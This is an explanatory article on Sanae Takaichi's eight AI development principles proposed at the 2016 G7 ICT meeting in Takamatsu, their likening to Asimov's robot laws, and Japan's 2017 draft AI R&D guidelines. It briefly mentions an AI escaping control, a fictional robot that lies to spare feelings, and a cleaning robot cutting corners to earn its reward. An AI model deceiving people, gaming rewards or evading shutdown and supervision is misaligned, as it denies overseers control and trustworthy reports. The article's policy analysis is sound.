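# Sanae Takaichi's 2016 G7 proposal on AI development principles and its description as "robot laws"

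## What did Takaichi propose in Takamatsu, and what did the G7 agree to?

In April 2016, the G7's information and communications technology (ICT) ministers met in Takamatsu, Japan. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications and later its prime minister, gave the other G7 governments a one-page list of eight principles for artificial intelligence (AI) research and development: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Commentators have since likened them to the Three Laws of Robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov wrote for the robots in his fiction. The ministers backed Takaichi's call for an international discussion of such principles but did not adopt her list.

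### The meeting and the study group

Takaichi's ministry (MIC), which is responsible for telecommunications and broadcasting in Japan, hosted the meeting on 29 and 30 April as one of the ministerial gatherings tied to the Ise-Shima summit in late May. The G7's ICT ministers had last met in 1995, according to Digital Watch's *Open forum*. The programme in MIC's own report on the event, *G7香川高松・情報通信大臣会合（伊勢志摩サミット・関係閣僚会合）報告* (2016), allows two and a half hours on the Friday afternoon and seventy minutes on the Saturday morning for four agenda items, which ranged from cybersecurity to ageing societies. AI came up under the first item, on innovation and growth. Not every delegation was led by a minister; the attendance list in MIC's *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016) has an assistant deputy minister for Canada and a director general for France.

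The month before, AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. MIC wrote in its 2016 white paper on ICT, *平成28年版情報通信白書 人工知能(AI)の現状と未来*, that the result was a great shock to the world. Takaichi took her list from *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), the interim report of a study group on "AI networking", dated 15 April. MIC had set up the group in February 2016, with 37 members from engineering, law, economics and philosophy under Osamu Sudo, a professor at the University of Tokyo. The report's opening pages reflect the same unease. The group noted that machines now often beat people at Go and shogi, and that some feared humanity would lose its jobs to AI and end up under its rule. The group argued that because people still design the systems and write the rules, they should agree on guiding principles while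 the technology is young.

In June 2015, before the match, an earlier MIC panel had already put principles for research and development first among five tasks that needed early attention.

The group used "AI networking" to mean building and improving communications networks that include AI. It called such a network an "AI network system" and expected development in four stages. In the first, each AI helps people on its own, perhaps over the internet. In the second, AIs connect and coordinate, as when a self-driving car, sensors on utility poles and remote servers pass information about the road surface to the cars behind. In the third, the systems extend human physical and mental abilities, and in the fourth, people and AI network systems coexist. The term was broader than it sounds, because the group reasoned that almost any AI can be connected to a network and so treated AI in general as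 a component of these systems.

The group was optimistic about the economics and estimated 121 trillion yen in additional annual output by 2045. It also listed risks, which MIC's Institute for Information and Communications Policy (総務省情報通信政策研究所) divides into two types in its overview of the report (2016). Hacking, network faults, opaque algorithms and loss of human control are functional failures. The other risks concern law and rights, and include accidents, crime, invasions of privacy, covert manipulation of people's decisions and damage to democracy. The institute listed both runaway systems and the arrival of a superintelligence under loss of control. Several of the eight principles seem to respond directly to specific risks on this list.

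### The eight principles

Takaichi's delegation handed out a page from MIC titled *ＡＩの研究開発の原則の策定* ("Formulating principles for AI research and development"). It describes a need to start considering principles that could become an international point of reference, with the participation of those affected and with the privacy and security guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) as models. The principles had not yet been written, but the page lists eight items that they should "at least" contain.

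The choice of OECD guidelines as models also suggests that MIC had soft law in mind, meaning written rules that guide conduct without legal force or penalties. The interim report had left the form open and proposed a study of how to divide the work between hard law, such as administrative and criminal regulation, and soft law, such as agreements among stakeholders. The handout has no clause on legal force. The ministry made the non-binding intent explicit only in later accounts. In *Towards AI Network Society* (2018), for example, ministry official Yukiko Tsuchiya described Takaichi's aim as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework".

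Each principle is a single sentence. Most of these sentences have no grammatical subject, which Japanese permits, but as principles for research and development they primarily address developers. The study group's final report, *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016) ("Impacts and risks of AI networking"), published seven weeks later, contains robot scenarios that make it easier to see what following the principles would involve in practice. The group did not match scenarios to principles; the pairings below are for illustration.

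1. Transparency: ensure that people can explain and verify how an AI network system behaves. If several AIs jointly steer a robot and no one can tell why it moved, investigators need logs to consult afterwards.
2. User assistance: take care that the system supports its users and gives them suitable opportunities to choose. A household should be able to turn down goods that a drone delivers because a robot picked up on a conversation.
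3. Controllability: ensure that humans can control the system. When an attacker hijacks a robot's firmware, someone must be able to cut it off from the network, stop it and restore it.
4. Security: ensure that the system is robust and reliable. It should resist hackers, and a slow or broken connection should not set a robot moving in unexpected ways.
5. Safety: take care that the system does not endanger the life or body of users and third parties. The developer of a partly automated car has to reckon with a driver whose hands are off the wheel when an emergency comes.
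6. Privacy: take care that the system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties. A service robot that profiles its owner's health could otherwise spread false or stigmatising information.
7. Ethics: respect human dignity and individual autonomy in the research and development of AI for networks. The scenarios here include robots that steer a person's decisions by filtering what he or she sees, and robots that recreate the dead.
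8. Accountability: developers should answer to users and other stakeholders. After a failure they would have to explain what happened and what they are doing about it.

The handout uses stronger verbs for some principles than for others. Developers are to "ensure" (確保する) transparency, controllability and security, but for safety, privacy and user assistance they are to "take care" or "give consideration" (配慮する). A developer who seriously weighed the danger to bystanders but still built a machine that hurt one could claim to have met the safety principle as written. The handout also does not rank the principles or explain how to settle conflicts between them, such as between transparency and privacy. It omits a passage from the interim report that called for balancing the values at stake, with regard for innovative research and fair competition, and for regular revision as the technology and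 its risks developed.

### What Takaichi asked for

According to MIC's slides from late 2016, *検討の背景及び今後の検討事項* ("Background and matters for future consideration"), Takaichi proposed that the G7 countries lead an international discussion of the social, economic, ethical and legal questions that AI networking raises. Governments, industry, academia and civil society would take part, with help from the OECD and other international organisations. Subjects for discussion would include the formulation of development principles and the effects of AI on society and the economy. MIC's records treat this proposal separately from the list of eight items that Takaichi handed out. The list accompanied the proposal as a *tatakidai*, Japanese for a rough draft put forward for others to criticise.

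The slides record that the participating countries supported Takaichi's proposal, and the study group wrote the same in June. MIC's Japanese report on the meeting is the most revealing source because its verbs vary from item to item. The ministers "agreed" (一致) on cooperation between Internet of Things associations. On AI, Japan made a proposal and "obtained support from each country" (賛同が得られた). On high-quality infrastructure, another Japanese proposal, the others were "generally" in favour. Support for the AI discussion thus ranked below formal agreement, but the report did not qualify it with "generally".

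The ministry's English outcomes paper and its separate English press release, *Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information and Communications Technology in Takamatsu* (2016), do not mention how the other countries reacted. Both begin item after item with what the ministers agreed, but begin the item on AI with "Japan proposed". All of these accounts come from the host ministry, which had an interest in a successful meeting, so the claim of unanimous support depends largely on the ministry's own reporting.

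### What the ministers adopted

The G7 agreed on three texts at the meeting. One of them, the *Charter for the Digitally Connected World*, sets out long-term goals and principles, mainly on human rights online, the free flow of information and internet access. It does not mention AI, though it includes a commitment to "facilitate R&D and adoption of emerging technologies".

The G7's Joint Declaration (2016), the action plan that accompanies the Charter, mentions AI only in paragraph 27, as one item in a list. There the ministers reaffirm their commitment to research on new technologies such as the Internet of Things, big data analysis, 5G networks, AI and robotics. They add that their policies should take the wider social and economic implications of such technologies into account while remaining technology neutral. That statement, and a later paragraph welcoming studies of the social and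 economic impact of ICT, could be read as echoing Takaichi's concerns. But paragraph 27 mainly encourages research, and it includes none of the eight principles as a rule for AI. Privacy and security appear elsewhere in the Declaration as general aims of internet policy.

The only passage on AI principles that the G7 adopted is in the annex, *G7 Opportunities for Collaboration* (2016). The annex lists national projects that other members might like to join, from a British 5G research centre to the digitisation of Italian cultural heritage. In one entry, Japan, Germany and Italy "welcome collaboration" on studying ICT services that use networked AI, autonomous systems and robotics. The partners would exchange information on the technology's effects on society and the economy, and on "possible principles in development of networked AI".

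That entry commits only three of the seven countries, and only to talking and exchanging information. It describes the principles as "possible", has no text attached, sets no deadline and doesn't mention guidelines. The introduction to the annex goes a little further and encourages all G7 members to consider expanding their collaboration, but this applies to all the listed initiatives, including the 5G centre. In its Japanese summary of the annex, MIC credited the work to Japan, Germany and the OECD, and left Italy out.

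Takaichi had said she would pass the results on to the heads of government at Ise-Shima. In its report on the meeting, MIC also summarised what the leaders then wrote about digital matters. The summary includes their welcome of the Charter but nothing about AI principles.

### The press conference

The delegations met reporters together on 30 April, and MIC published an English transcript, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016). Interpreters worked in five languages, so the exact English wording of Takaichi's remarks deserves only modest weight. Takaichi told reporters that people say AI will one day match human intelligence, and that it will bring revolutionary change to society and the economy. She said the G7 should therefore work with the OECD, the International Telecommunication Union and others "to assess AI's impact to economy and society and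 to develop AI development principles". She spoke of human prosperity and the benefits of innovation, and did not describe robots as a physical threat.

When a reporter from the broadcaster NHK asked for the meeting's single most important outcome, Takaichi named the revival of the ministerial meetings themselves, which Italy would continue the following year. She then mentioned AI as one of two areas in which Japan planned concrete work, and said Japan was "developing or discussing" guidelines. The seven other heads of delegation had already made opening statements, on topics including data flows, internet access and 5G. None had mentioned AI, not even the speakers for Germany and Italy, Japan's partners in the annex.

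Only a question from the news agency Kyodo brought the subject up with anyone else. Its reporter told Ed Vaizey, the British minister for the digital economy, that Takaichi had presented "eight basic rules" for developing AI, and asked for his view on setting up international rules of this kind. "Rules" was the reporter's word; the handout calls them principles. Vaizey praised the Japanese government's "very sensible approach" in raising the issue, said that the meeting had pushed AI further up his own government's agenda, and hoped to collaborate with Japan "in refining these principles and working with these principles going forward". He did not directly answer the question about international rules. The transcript contains no other delegation's reaction to the eight principles. Vaizey's reply confirms that at least one government knew of the list and liked it, but his hope of refining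 the principles shows that he treated them as a draft.

### What "the G7 agreed" can mean

MIC's later shorthand is easy to misread. Tsuchiya wrote in 2018 that "the participating countries agreed to her proposal", which is a fair summary if "proposal" means Takaichi's suggestion at the meeting that the G7 should lead an international discussion, with principles for AI development among its subjects. According to the ministry, all the participants supported that suggestion, and Vaizey's answer and the entry in the annex are consistent with this. When the G7 ministers met in Turin in September 2017, their annex on AI similarly referred to "the debate initiated by the 2016 G7 ICT Ministerial in Takamatsu".

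None of the three adopted texts supports the claim that the G7 agreed on eight principles for AI. The claim that it agreed to draw up AI guidelines is closer but still inaccurate, because three members discussed "possible principles" and the seven did not jointly decide to produce a document. Japan took on the drafting, and MIC set up a new expert body in October 2016 to begin it.

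## Were the principles a modern version of Asimov's robot laws?

The principles only partly resemble Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Both are concerned with human safety and human control, but Asimov wrote his laws for robots to follow, while the Japanese principles are for the people who develop AI. MIC's handout does not use the word "robot". One of the OECD documents on which the eight principles were modelled, the 1980 privacy guidelines, also contains eight principles and also ends with accountability.

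### What the press wrote

In April 2016 journalists called the ministry's proposed principles "rules". Before the meeting, The Japan Times reported that the government would propose "basic rules" for AI research and development, and mentioned a "concern that AI could eventually pose a threat to humans". The rest of the article is less dramatic and covers human dignity, privacy, the accountability of developers, fair competition, and copyright in music and novels created through AI. After the first day of talks, the newspaper again wrote of "basic rules" and reported Takaichi's remark that she was "generally supported" in calling for further discussion. The ministry later made the slightly stronger claim that every country had supported her.

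The most forceful wording is in *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers*, a report from Tokyo that the Thai newspaper The Nation published on 16 April 2016. The article says the Japanese government wanted "international rules with which AI developers will have to comply", and that more and more people thought it necessary to stop AI from "running out of control and harming humans". A few lines later it calls the principles "guidelines", a much softer term. The study group had left the legal form of the principles open, so "have to comply" went further than the documents did.

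The Nation previewed three of the principles: AI should not endanger human life; people should be able to stop it in an emergency and "correct wrong trains of thought"; and it should be able to protect itself from cyberattacks. Asimov's laws cover similar subjects in the same order: harm to humans, human command, and the robot's protection of itself. The article does not mention Asimov, and the cyberattack principle only loosely resembles his third law, because it is meant to keep malicious people from taking control of the AI, not to protect the machine for its own sake. Even so, someone who learned of the proposal from this article could easily have thought of the Three Laws, and would have learned nothing about transparency or accountability.

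It is unclear who first compared the eight principles to Asimov's laws. Searches in Japanese and English found no press article from 2016 that makes the comparison or calls the principles "robot laws". But they also found no Japanese-language newspaper coverage of the principles from that year, so a Japanese journalist could have made the comparison in an article that isn't online.

Journalists mentioned Asimov when they wrote about other lists. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and several partner institutions, described five unsolved technical problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from cutting corners to earn its reward. ITPro's *Read Google's five rules for human-friendly AI* presented these problems as rules "superseding" the Three Laws. When a gathering of experts produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles in January 2017, Gizmodo Australia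 opened its report with Asimov. Someone could have attached his name to the Japanese list later in the same way, whatever its drafters intended.

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, put Asimov's Three Laws at the top of a chronological list of ethical principles in Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* (2018). He did so because Asimov had established the idea that principles should govern robots, and because people had drafted many later sets "as a direct response". His remark doesn't settle whether Takaichi's eight principles were such a response, because his list omits them and has no entries between British principles of 2010 and January 2017. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) has the same gap.

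People closer to the policy have used other names. Takaichi, by then prime minister, called the list "AI development principles" (AI開発原則) in a message to an international meeting on AI, *広島 AI プロセス・フレンズグループ第２回対面会合 高市総理メッセージ* (2026). The law professor Souichirou Kozuka used the term "Robo-laws" in *Japan’s Response to New Technologies* (2018), but for a European Parliament proposal for civil-law rules on robotics. He contrasted that proposal with the non-binding draft that MIC's experts had produced in 2017. Kozuka also warned that readers might focus on the draft's principles because of their "rule-like style" and overlook the text around them. He found no sign in the draft of the love of robots that foreigners often attribute to the Japanese.

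### The two texts compared

Asimov introduced the Three Laws in his 1942 story "Runaround", which he later included in *I, Robot* (1950). Under the First Law, a robot "may not injure a human being" or let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders, except where an order conflicts with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. In the stories, manufacturers build the laws into the robots' brains, so a robot cannot decide to ignore them.

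Asimov's laws are built into his fictional robots, but nobody could build the eight principles into a machine that way. "Ensure that people can explain and verify how the system behaves" is a task for engineers and would be useless as a rule for a robot. The accountability principle makes people responsible, whereas Asimov's laws do not mention the manufacturer.

The ethical guidelines adopted in February 2017 by the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, an academic body, come closer to Asimov in this respect. They mostly concern the conduct of the society's members, but the ninth article, which Robohub reproduces in Winfield's list, requires an AI to abide by the same policies "in the same manner as the members" if it is to become a member or quasi-member. MIC's list has no such provision.

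The Japanese principles are also worded less strictly than Asimov's laws. The First Law's "may not injure" is an absolute prohibition, whereas the Japanese safety principle uses only the softer "take care". The 2017 draft, as Kozuka quotes it, has developers "take it into consideration" that AI systems will not infringe privacy. The First Law is broader too, because it covers inaction. A delivery robot that rolled past an injured pedestrian would break it, but the robot's developer would not have violated the safety principle, which concerns only dangers that the system itself creates.

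Asimov's laws have a strict order of priority, which settles many conflicts in advance. A robot ordered to attack a bystander must refuse because the First Law outranks the Second, but a robot ordered to walk into a furnace must obey because the Second outranks the Third. The eight principles are not ranked. If an operator tells a warehouse robot to drive through a crowded aisle, the principle of controllability suggests that the command should work, while the principle of safety suggests that the developer should have built in a refusal. The developer has to choose between them.

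The First Law and the safety principle overlap most, since both are meant to keep machines from hurting people. The Second Law also has something in common with the controllability principle, but a robot that a technician can switch off is controllable even if it takes orders from no one else. And a robot that obeyed every human being, as the Second Law requires, would fail MIC's security principle, which is meant partly to keep outsiders from taking over.

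The Third Law has no counterpart in Takaichi's list, and Asimov's laws don't cover privacy, transparency, accountability or a user's opportunities to choose. His laws can even work against transparency. In the 1941 story "Liar!", a mind-reading robot tells people comforting falsehoods because it considers hurt feelings a form of harm. The developer of such a system would struggle to meet at least the transparency principle.

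### British principles and Japanese "robot law"

The Japanese list looks much more like a set of principles that a British research-council workshop drafted in 2010 and published online the next year than like Asimov's laws. According to the text in Robohub, "Humans, not Robots, are responsible agents", and robots are tools and products. Under these principles, designers should make robots safe and secure and respect privacy. A robot's "machine nature should be transparent", and it should be possible to say who is legally responsible for it. The eight Japanese principles also cover privacy, safety, security, transparency and responsibility.

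According to MIC's minutes, the researcher Ema Tanaka summarised the British principles for the study group's subcommittee on law and risk on 16 May 2016. This was more than two weeks after the Takamatsu meeting, so her summary could not have been a source for the principles proposed there. Some members may have known the British principles earlier, since they had been online for five years, but nothing in the minutes indicates that they did.

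At the same session another speaker discussed guidelines for regulating robots, and four members presented risk scenarios about them. Robots then became the worked example in the MIC study group's June report. This focus on robots may have strengthened the association with "robot laws" afterwards, but it came too late to explain the wording of the list, which the G7 had already seen. The same is true of the European proposals. MIC's own survey dates the European Parliament committee's first draft to May 2016, and Tanaka covered the proposals in *欧米におけるAI・ロボティックスにかかる合意形成の動向* (2017), a briefing for the drafters of the ministry's guidelines.

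The phrase "robot law" can mislead, because Japanese lawyers use it (ロボット法) for the study of the law that applies to people who make, sell or use robots. Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, has worked towards basic principles for this field. In *The Principal Japanese AI and Robot Law* (2018), he started from the premise that AI and robots are tools "which only operate according to human intentions", and worried about what would happen when autonomous robots were everywhere. Like Asimov, he was concerned about machines that endanger people, but he looked to human legal institutions for the answer.

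Shimpo also clearly distinguished principles from law. In a later article for MIC's research journal, "Do AI principles work?", he proposed moving beyond non-binding principles, for example by writing them into a basic law or into legally required disclosures. The proposal would make little sense if Japan's principles had already been laws. Neither Shimpo's work nor the British text appears in the April handout.

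### Hirano's bridge problem

Six months after the Takamatsu meeting, Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, a lawyer and another scholar of robot law, compared the two lists at the first meeting of MIC's subcommittee on development principles. His presentation, given on 8 November, was *AI-NW研究開発８原則とロボット工学３原則* (2016) ("The eight principles for AI networking R&D and the three principles of robotics"). No earlier explicit comparison has been found. Hirano used the Three Laws as a well-known example of how hard it is to draft such rules, and did not argue that the study group had borrowed from Asimov.

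Hirano's main example was the "bridge problem", which goes back to a 2012 *New Yorker* piece by the psychologist Gary Marcus. A self-driving car with one occupant is crossing a bridge when a school bus swerves in front of it. The car can go straight and kill the bus driver and 30 to 40 children, or turn right, towards the railing, and kill its occupant. Utilitarians, who judge an action by its effect on everyone's welfare, might recommend the turn. Hirano noted that manufacturers would supposedly tend to prefer going straight.

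Several of the eight principles apply to this case. Hirano cited the fear that manufacturers might secretly design cars to protect their occupants no matter how much harm this did to others, and that no one would be able to tell why a complex AI had made that choice. This would be a transparency problem. If the manufacturer fixed the setting without asking, it could also override an occupant who would prefer to spare the children, which would go against the principle of user assistance. Under ethics, he asked whether driving on was right, and under accountability, whether society would accept it as responsible. These questions are useful to put to a carmaker, but they don't determine which way the car should go.

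Hirano concluded that the safety principle, which should help most, did not settle the choice as it stood, because it protects both "users and third parties". Driving on kills third parties, and turning kills the user. Asimov's First Law fails in the same way, because the robot injures a human being whichever option it takes. Ranking the laws doesn't help either, since the conflict arises within a single law.

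Hirano likened the car's position to that of the robot in "Runaround", but the parallel is loose. In the story, a robot on Mercury circles a dangerous pool because a casually worded order pulls it forward and an unusually strong instinct for self-preservation pushes it back. One of the humans ends this conflict between the Second and Third Laws by putting himself in danger, which triggers the First Law. The car on the bridge has no higher law to resolve its conflict. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", also quoted in Hirano's slides, which forbids a robot to harm humanity, but it is hard to see how a rule about humanity as a whole would decide between one passenger and a busload of children.

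The failure also matters more for the Three Laws than for the safety principle. A robot needs an instruction it can act on at that moment, and the First Law doesn't provide one. A developer has years to take care, for instance by fitting better brakes and sensors so that the car rarely faces such a choice. That makes the principle easier to satisfy, but less informative in the case where a developer might want guidance. The ministry's 2017 draft partly addresses this. The carmaker would still have to choose, but according to Kozuka, the draft's comments encourage developers to explain to stakeholders what priority their design gives to the lives, bodies and property involved.

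Hirano raised two further difficulties, which affect almost any short list of rules. The first is vague wording. "Injure" in the First Law might or might not include hurt feelings, which is the puzzle in "Liar!". The Japanese principle of ethics is similarly vague, because "ethics" covers both utilitarianism and deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences), which often lead to different conclusions. The second difficulty is conflict between principles, such as safety and privacy, for which Hirano cited the American law professor Eugene Volokh's article "Tort Law vs. Privacy". For instance, a car that constantly films its driver for signs of drowsiness may prevent crashes, but it reduces the driver's privacy.

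In the second half of the presentation, Hirano turned from Asimov to the risks peculiar to AI and robots. He argued that these are mainly that people cannot control the systems and cannot trace why they went wrong. Both create problems for liability. If designers cannot control a system's behaviour, they may also be unable to foresee the accidents it causes, and courts may then find no negligence and hold no one responsible, which lawyers call a "liability gap". If no one can trace the cause of a failure, engineers also cannot fix it. Hirano's example was AlphaGo's single loss to Lee Sedol, in which the program reportedly played a move that even its developers could not understand.

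He then turned to a 2013 American case about a 2005 Toyota Camry that had accelerated unexpectedly. Either the driver had pressed the wrong pedal or the car had malfunctioned, and Toyota's software did not record its failures. The federal court held that the missing evidence did not clear the company. The absence of a recorded fault would have supported Toyota if the software had tracked its failures, but without such tracking it was "merely inconclusive". A developer who took the transparency principle seriously would have good reason to make a robot record its failures, but a robot could follow all of Asimov's laws without doing so.

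## How did the ministry turn the principles into guidelines?

Between October 2016 and July 2017, an expert body at MIC expanded the eight principles into the Draft AI R&D Guidelines, which contained a statement of purpose, definitions, and nine principles with comments on each. The wording became softer. Under the 2016 list, developers were to "ensure" that humans can control AI, but under the 2017 draft they were to "pay attention" to controllability. Many commenters feared regulation, and the drafters responded mainly by stating more clearly that the text was not binding.

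### The drafting body

In its June 2016 report, the study group that wrote the eight principles recommended adding an explanation to each one and calling the combined text "AI development guidelines". MIC then reorganised the group as the Conference toward AI Network Society, which first met on 31 October. Kozuka counts 34 members and four advisers. The subcommittee on development principles did most of the drafting. It was chaired by Hirano, who had compared the principles with Asimov's laws at its first meeting. Another subcommittee assessed the effects of AI on society and the economy. The Conference and its subcommittees held 15 meetings by June 2017, according to MIC's July 2017 version of the Conference's report.

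The Conference was an informal body with no basis in law, unlike the councils that examine important bills for Japanese ministries. MIC's research institute ran it, rather than one of the ministry's policy sections. Kozuka thinks this arrangement made the guidelines more theoretical and let the members take up subjects that belong to other ministries, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

The Conference also slightly overstated its mandate. It wrote in the introduction to its report that the G7 had "agreed" (合意) to keep working towards AI development guidelines, but in three later passages it mentioned only support.

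### The December list of issues

The institute's staff drew up a list of eleven issues dated 13 December 2016. On 28 December they opened a revised version to public comment until 31 January 2017. They phrased most of their proposals as questions.

One question was whether to add a principle of collaboration, so that AI systems from different makers could connect and work together. Hirano had argued for considering it because future AIs would interact in complex ways. The staff also wanted to emphasise the benefits of AI networking, and one member had warned that too much talk of risk would leave an unhappy impression.

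In the consultation paper, the staff compared two positions for the new principle of collaboration. Putting it first would show that the guidelines were about networks and would mention a benefit before the risks. The disadvantage was that compatibility, unlike transparency and controllability, is not a problem peculiar to AI, but the drafters still put collaboration first.

The staff also asked whether the guidelines needed a rule for conflicts between principles. They suggested that a general commitment to balancing the values at stake might be enough, and the July draft does not rank the principles.

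The most contentious questions concerned enforcement. The staff thought it was too early to consider legislation, but they asked whether governments should require the AI they buy and the research they fund to meet conditions based on the principles. They also suggested that an independent body could certify AI systems that developers voluntarily submitted for assessment. If a certified system caused harm, the law might reduce the user's liability, for example by treating them as not negligent.

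### What the critics objected to

The subcommittee discussed the public comments on 16 February 2017. According to MIC's minutes, its technical adviser, Hori, had the impression that many people had misread the guidelines as binding regulation that would apply inside Japan. Another member, Itakura, thought the mistake was natural because a government ministry was drafting them. The consultation paper described the guidelines as non-binding but also mentioned procurement conditions and certification, so the fear of regulation had some basis.

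Some commenters had argued that strict guidelines for Japan alone would hurt its companies. Hori replied that if Japan had no governance of AI at all, its companies might be shut out of American and European markets. Hirano added that many people were anxious about AI and guidelines that eased their fears would help both development and adoption.

Several members shared the critics' concerns. Kuze, whose stand-in at a July meeting was an adviser from IBM Japan, said the text had become much less constraining but still seemed too strict. Kuze also wanted the statement of purpose to be worded less negatively, and praised the positive opening of the Asilomar principles. Nakanishi traced some of the strictness to the OECD privacy and security guidelines that had served as models, and asked the group to check that the principles would not hold back innovation.

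Sugihara, whose July stand-in came from Google, said companies did not want conservative or arbitrary principles. Sugihara preferred to promote AI principles by sharing good practice rather than imposing conditions. Sugihara also objected to the loose use of "black box", because people can see a neural network's inputs and outputs even if they may not understand what each layer does.

Another member, Hayashi, warned that if standards bodies defined how to comply, companies holding patents on those standards could gain market power. Yuasa, also a member, expected criminals to use AI and wanted the rules on logs and security to take that into account.

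At the start of the same meeting, the secretariat reported that a member named Maruyama had asked to resign. The minutes don't include Maruyama's first name, employer or reason for resigning, so they don't show whether the resignation was a protest against the guidelines.

### What changed after the consultation

According to the Conference's report, the drafters responded to comments by making it explicit that developers were not required to comply with the guidelines. Developers would instead pay attention to certain matters and explain to users and others how they had dealt with them. The report's outline of the finished guidelines omits the procurement conditions, certification and reduced liability from December. Governments are to encourage dialogue and support research, and standards bodies are to publish recommended models.

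The comments also led the drafters to define AI. The staff had at first proposed leaving the term undefined because researchers disagree about its meaning. Commenters and members disagreed about the definition's scope. Some wanted it to cover only AI with human-like autonomy, and others only specialised AI without autonomy. The drafters chose a definition that could include both.

In March 2017 MIC held an international forum at the University of Tokyo, with speakers from American, European and OECD institutions. The Conference reported broad agreement there that a "non-regulatory and non-binding" approach was appropriate. MIC took comments on the full draft from 14 June to 7 July, after which the guidelines needed only slight changes, according to the Conference.

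### Purpose, philosophies and scope

The guidelines' stated purpose is to increase the benefits of AI systems and limit their risks, so as to protect users and stop risks from spreading. The larger goal is a human-centred "Wisdom Network Society", in which people use networked AI to combine their knowledge and judgement. Kozuka finds this idea too abstract, and perhaps too idealistic, to be a policy goal.

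The drafters then set out five "basic philosophies":

1. Create a human-centred society in which everyone benefits from AI networks and which respects human dignity and individual autonomy.
2. Share the guidelines internationally as non-binding soft law, together with examples of good practice.
3. Balance the benefits and risks of AI networks.
4. Stay technologically neutral and avoid placing an "excessive burden" on developers.
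5. Keep reviewing the guidelines and revise them as needed.

Technological neutrality means that the guidelines should not favour or obstruct a particular technique, such as deep learning. Developers using different techniques may follow the same principle in different ways.

In the guidelines, "AI" means both AI software and any system that contains it, such as a robot or a cloud service. The guidelines define AI software as software that can change its own output or program as people use it, for instance by learning from data. The drafters based the definition on this ability because a system that keeps learning may create risks that its developer could not foresee or prevent.

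The definition was aimed mainly at existing, specialised AI, but it also covers future artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) if it learns in this way. General AI was included partly because it was hard to separate from specialised AI and because the public feared more autonomous systems. A minority of members objected that general AI was still far off and that including it could restrict research.

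Preferred Networks, a Japanese machine-learning company, criticised the definition in a May 2018 opinion addressed to a government panel on principles for a human-centred AI society. The company pointed out that ordinary software changes its output all the time. A Japanese typing program reorders its suggestions according to what the user has typed before, and shopping sites adapt to each customer. The company argued that if the definition was meant to be that broad, the principles should be about information systems in general and drop the vague word "AI".

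The criticism is persuasive because software does not become unpredictable just by remembering a user's habits. The drafters limited the practical effect by having developers do only what is possible or reasonable given the technology and its use. A typing program would therefore need far less attention than a self-driving car, even though both count as AI.

The company also warned against basing policy on fiction. Its example was a story about a future family with human-like household robots, rather than anything by Asimov. An MIC "future design team" had written the story for a different project. The company argued that such stories are easy to discuss but can distract people from realistic risks.

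The guidelines apply only to AI systems that can connect to a network, because their effects can cross borders immediately. They cover all developers of such systems, including companies that offer their own AI as an online service. They exempt work in a closed laboratory or secure test environment, partly out of respect for academic freedom.

### From eight principles to nine

Each of the nine principles now has developers as its stated subject, whereas most of the 2016 sentences had no stated subject. The table paraphrases both versions of each principle in the 2017 order, with its 2016 position in brackets.

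| Principle | April 2016 | July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collaboration (new) | – | Pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work together |
| 2. Transparency (1) | Ensure that people can verify and explain the system's behaviour | Pay attention to whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain judgments |
| 3. Controllability (3) | Ensure that humans can control the system | Pay attention to the system's controllability |
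| 4. Safety (5) | Take care not to endanger the life or body of users and third parties | Take care not to harm their life, body or property through moving parts or other devices |
| 5. Security (4) | Ensure that the system is robust and reliable | Pay attention to the system's security |
| 6. Privacy (6) | Take care not to infringe the privacy of users and third parties | Essentially the same |
| 7. Ethics (7) | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy | The same |
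| 8. User assistance (2) | Take care to support users and give them suitable choices | Take care to make such support and choices possible |
| 9. Accountability (8) | Be accountable to users and other stakeholders | Endeavour to be accountable to them |

The drafters grouped the principles by purpose. The first, collaboration, mainly promotes the benefits of AI, the next six mainly limit its risks, and the last two are meant to make AI more acceptable to users.

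The guidelines dropped all three uses of "ensure" and instead ask developers to "endeavour" to achieve accountability. But the safety principle became slightly broader because it now also protects property. The comments on ethics, as Kozuka quotes them, also encourage developers to take measures against "unfair discrimination" caused by prejudice in a system's training data. The 2016 list did not mention discrimination.

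### Controllability and transparency in practice

For controllability, the December list proposed that developers first test an AI in a closed space with no outside network connection if they thought it likely to escape control or were unsure. Once the system was in use, people or "other trustworthy AI" would supervise it and be able to stop, disconnect or repair it.

The July draft still presents much of this as encouragement. According to Kozuka, its comments recommend "verification and validation in advance" and encourage developers to consider human supervision and countermeasures such as a shutdown. The Conference uses "verification" to mean checking that a system is formally consistent, and "validation" to mean checking that it is actually suitable.

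Suppose a company develops delivery drones that learn their own routes. It checks the control software against its specification, flies the drones in an enclosed area, and gives operators a way to ground them. If a drone later did not land when commanded, the company would have failed to "ensure" controllability under the 2016 wording, but it could reasonably say that it had paid attention to controllability under the 2017 wording.

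The transparency principle became narrower as well as softer. The 2016 version covered all of a system's behaviour. In December the staff divided it into inputs and outputs, communications, and judgments, and focused on AI that could endanger people or make important decisions about them. They said developers of such systems should make inputs, outputs and communications verifiable. For judgments, developers needed only to try, as far as was technically and economically feasible, because deep learning can make the reasoning hard to trace.

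The July principle refers to the verifiability of inputs and outputs and the "explainability" of judgments. In a loan assessment system, for example, a log could show which data the system received and what score it gave, but explaining why it gave that score is harder. This distinction also fits Sugihara's point about neural networks, although the staff had drawn it before the February meeting.

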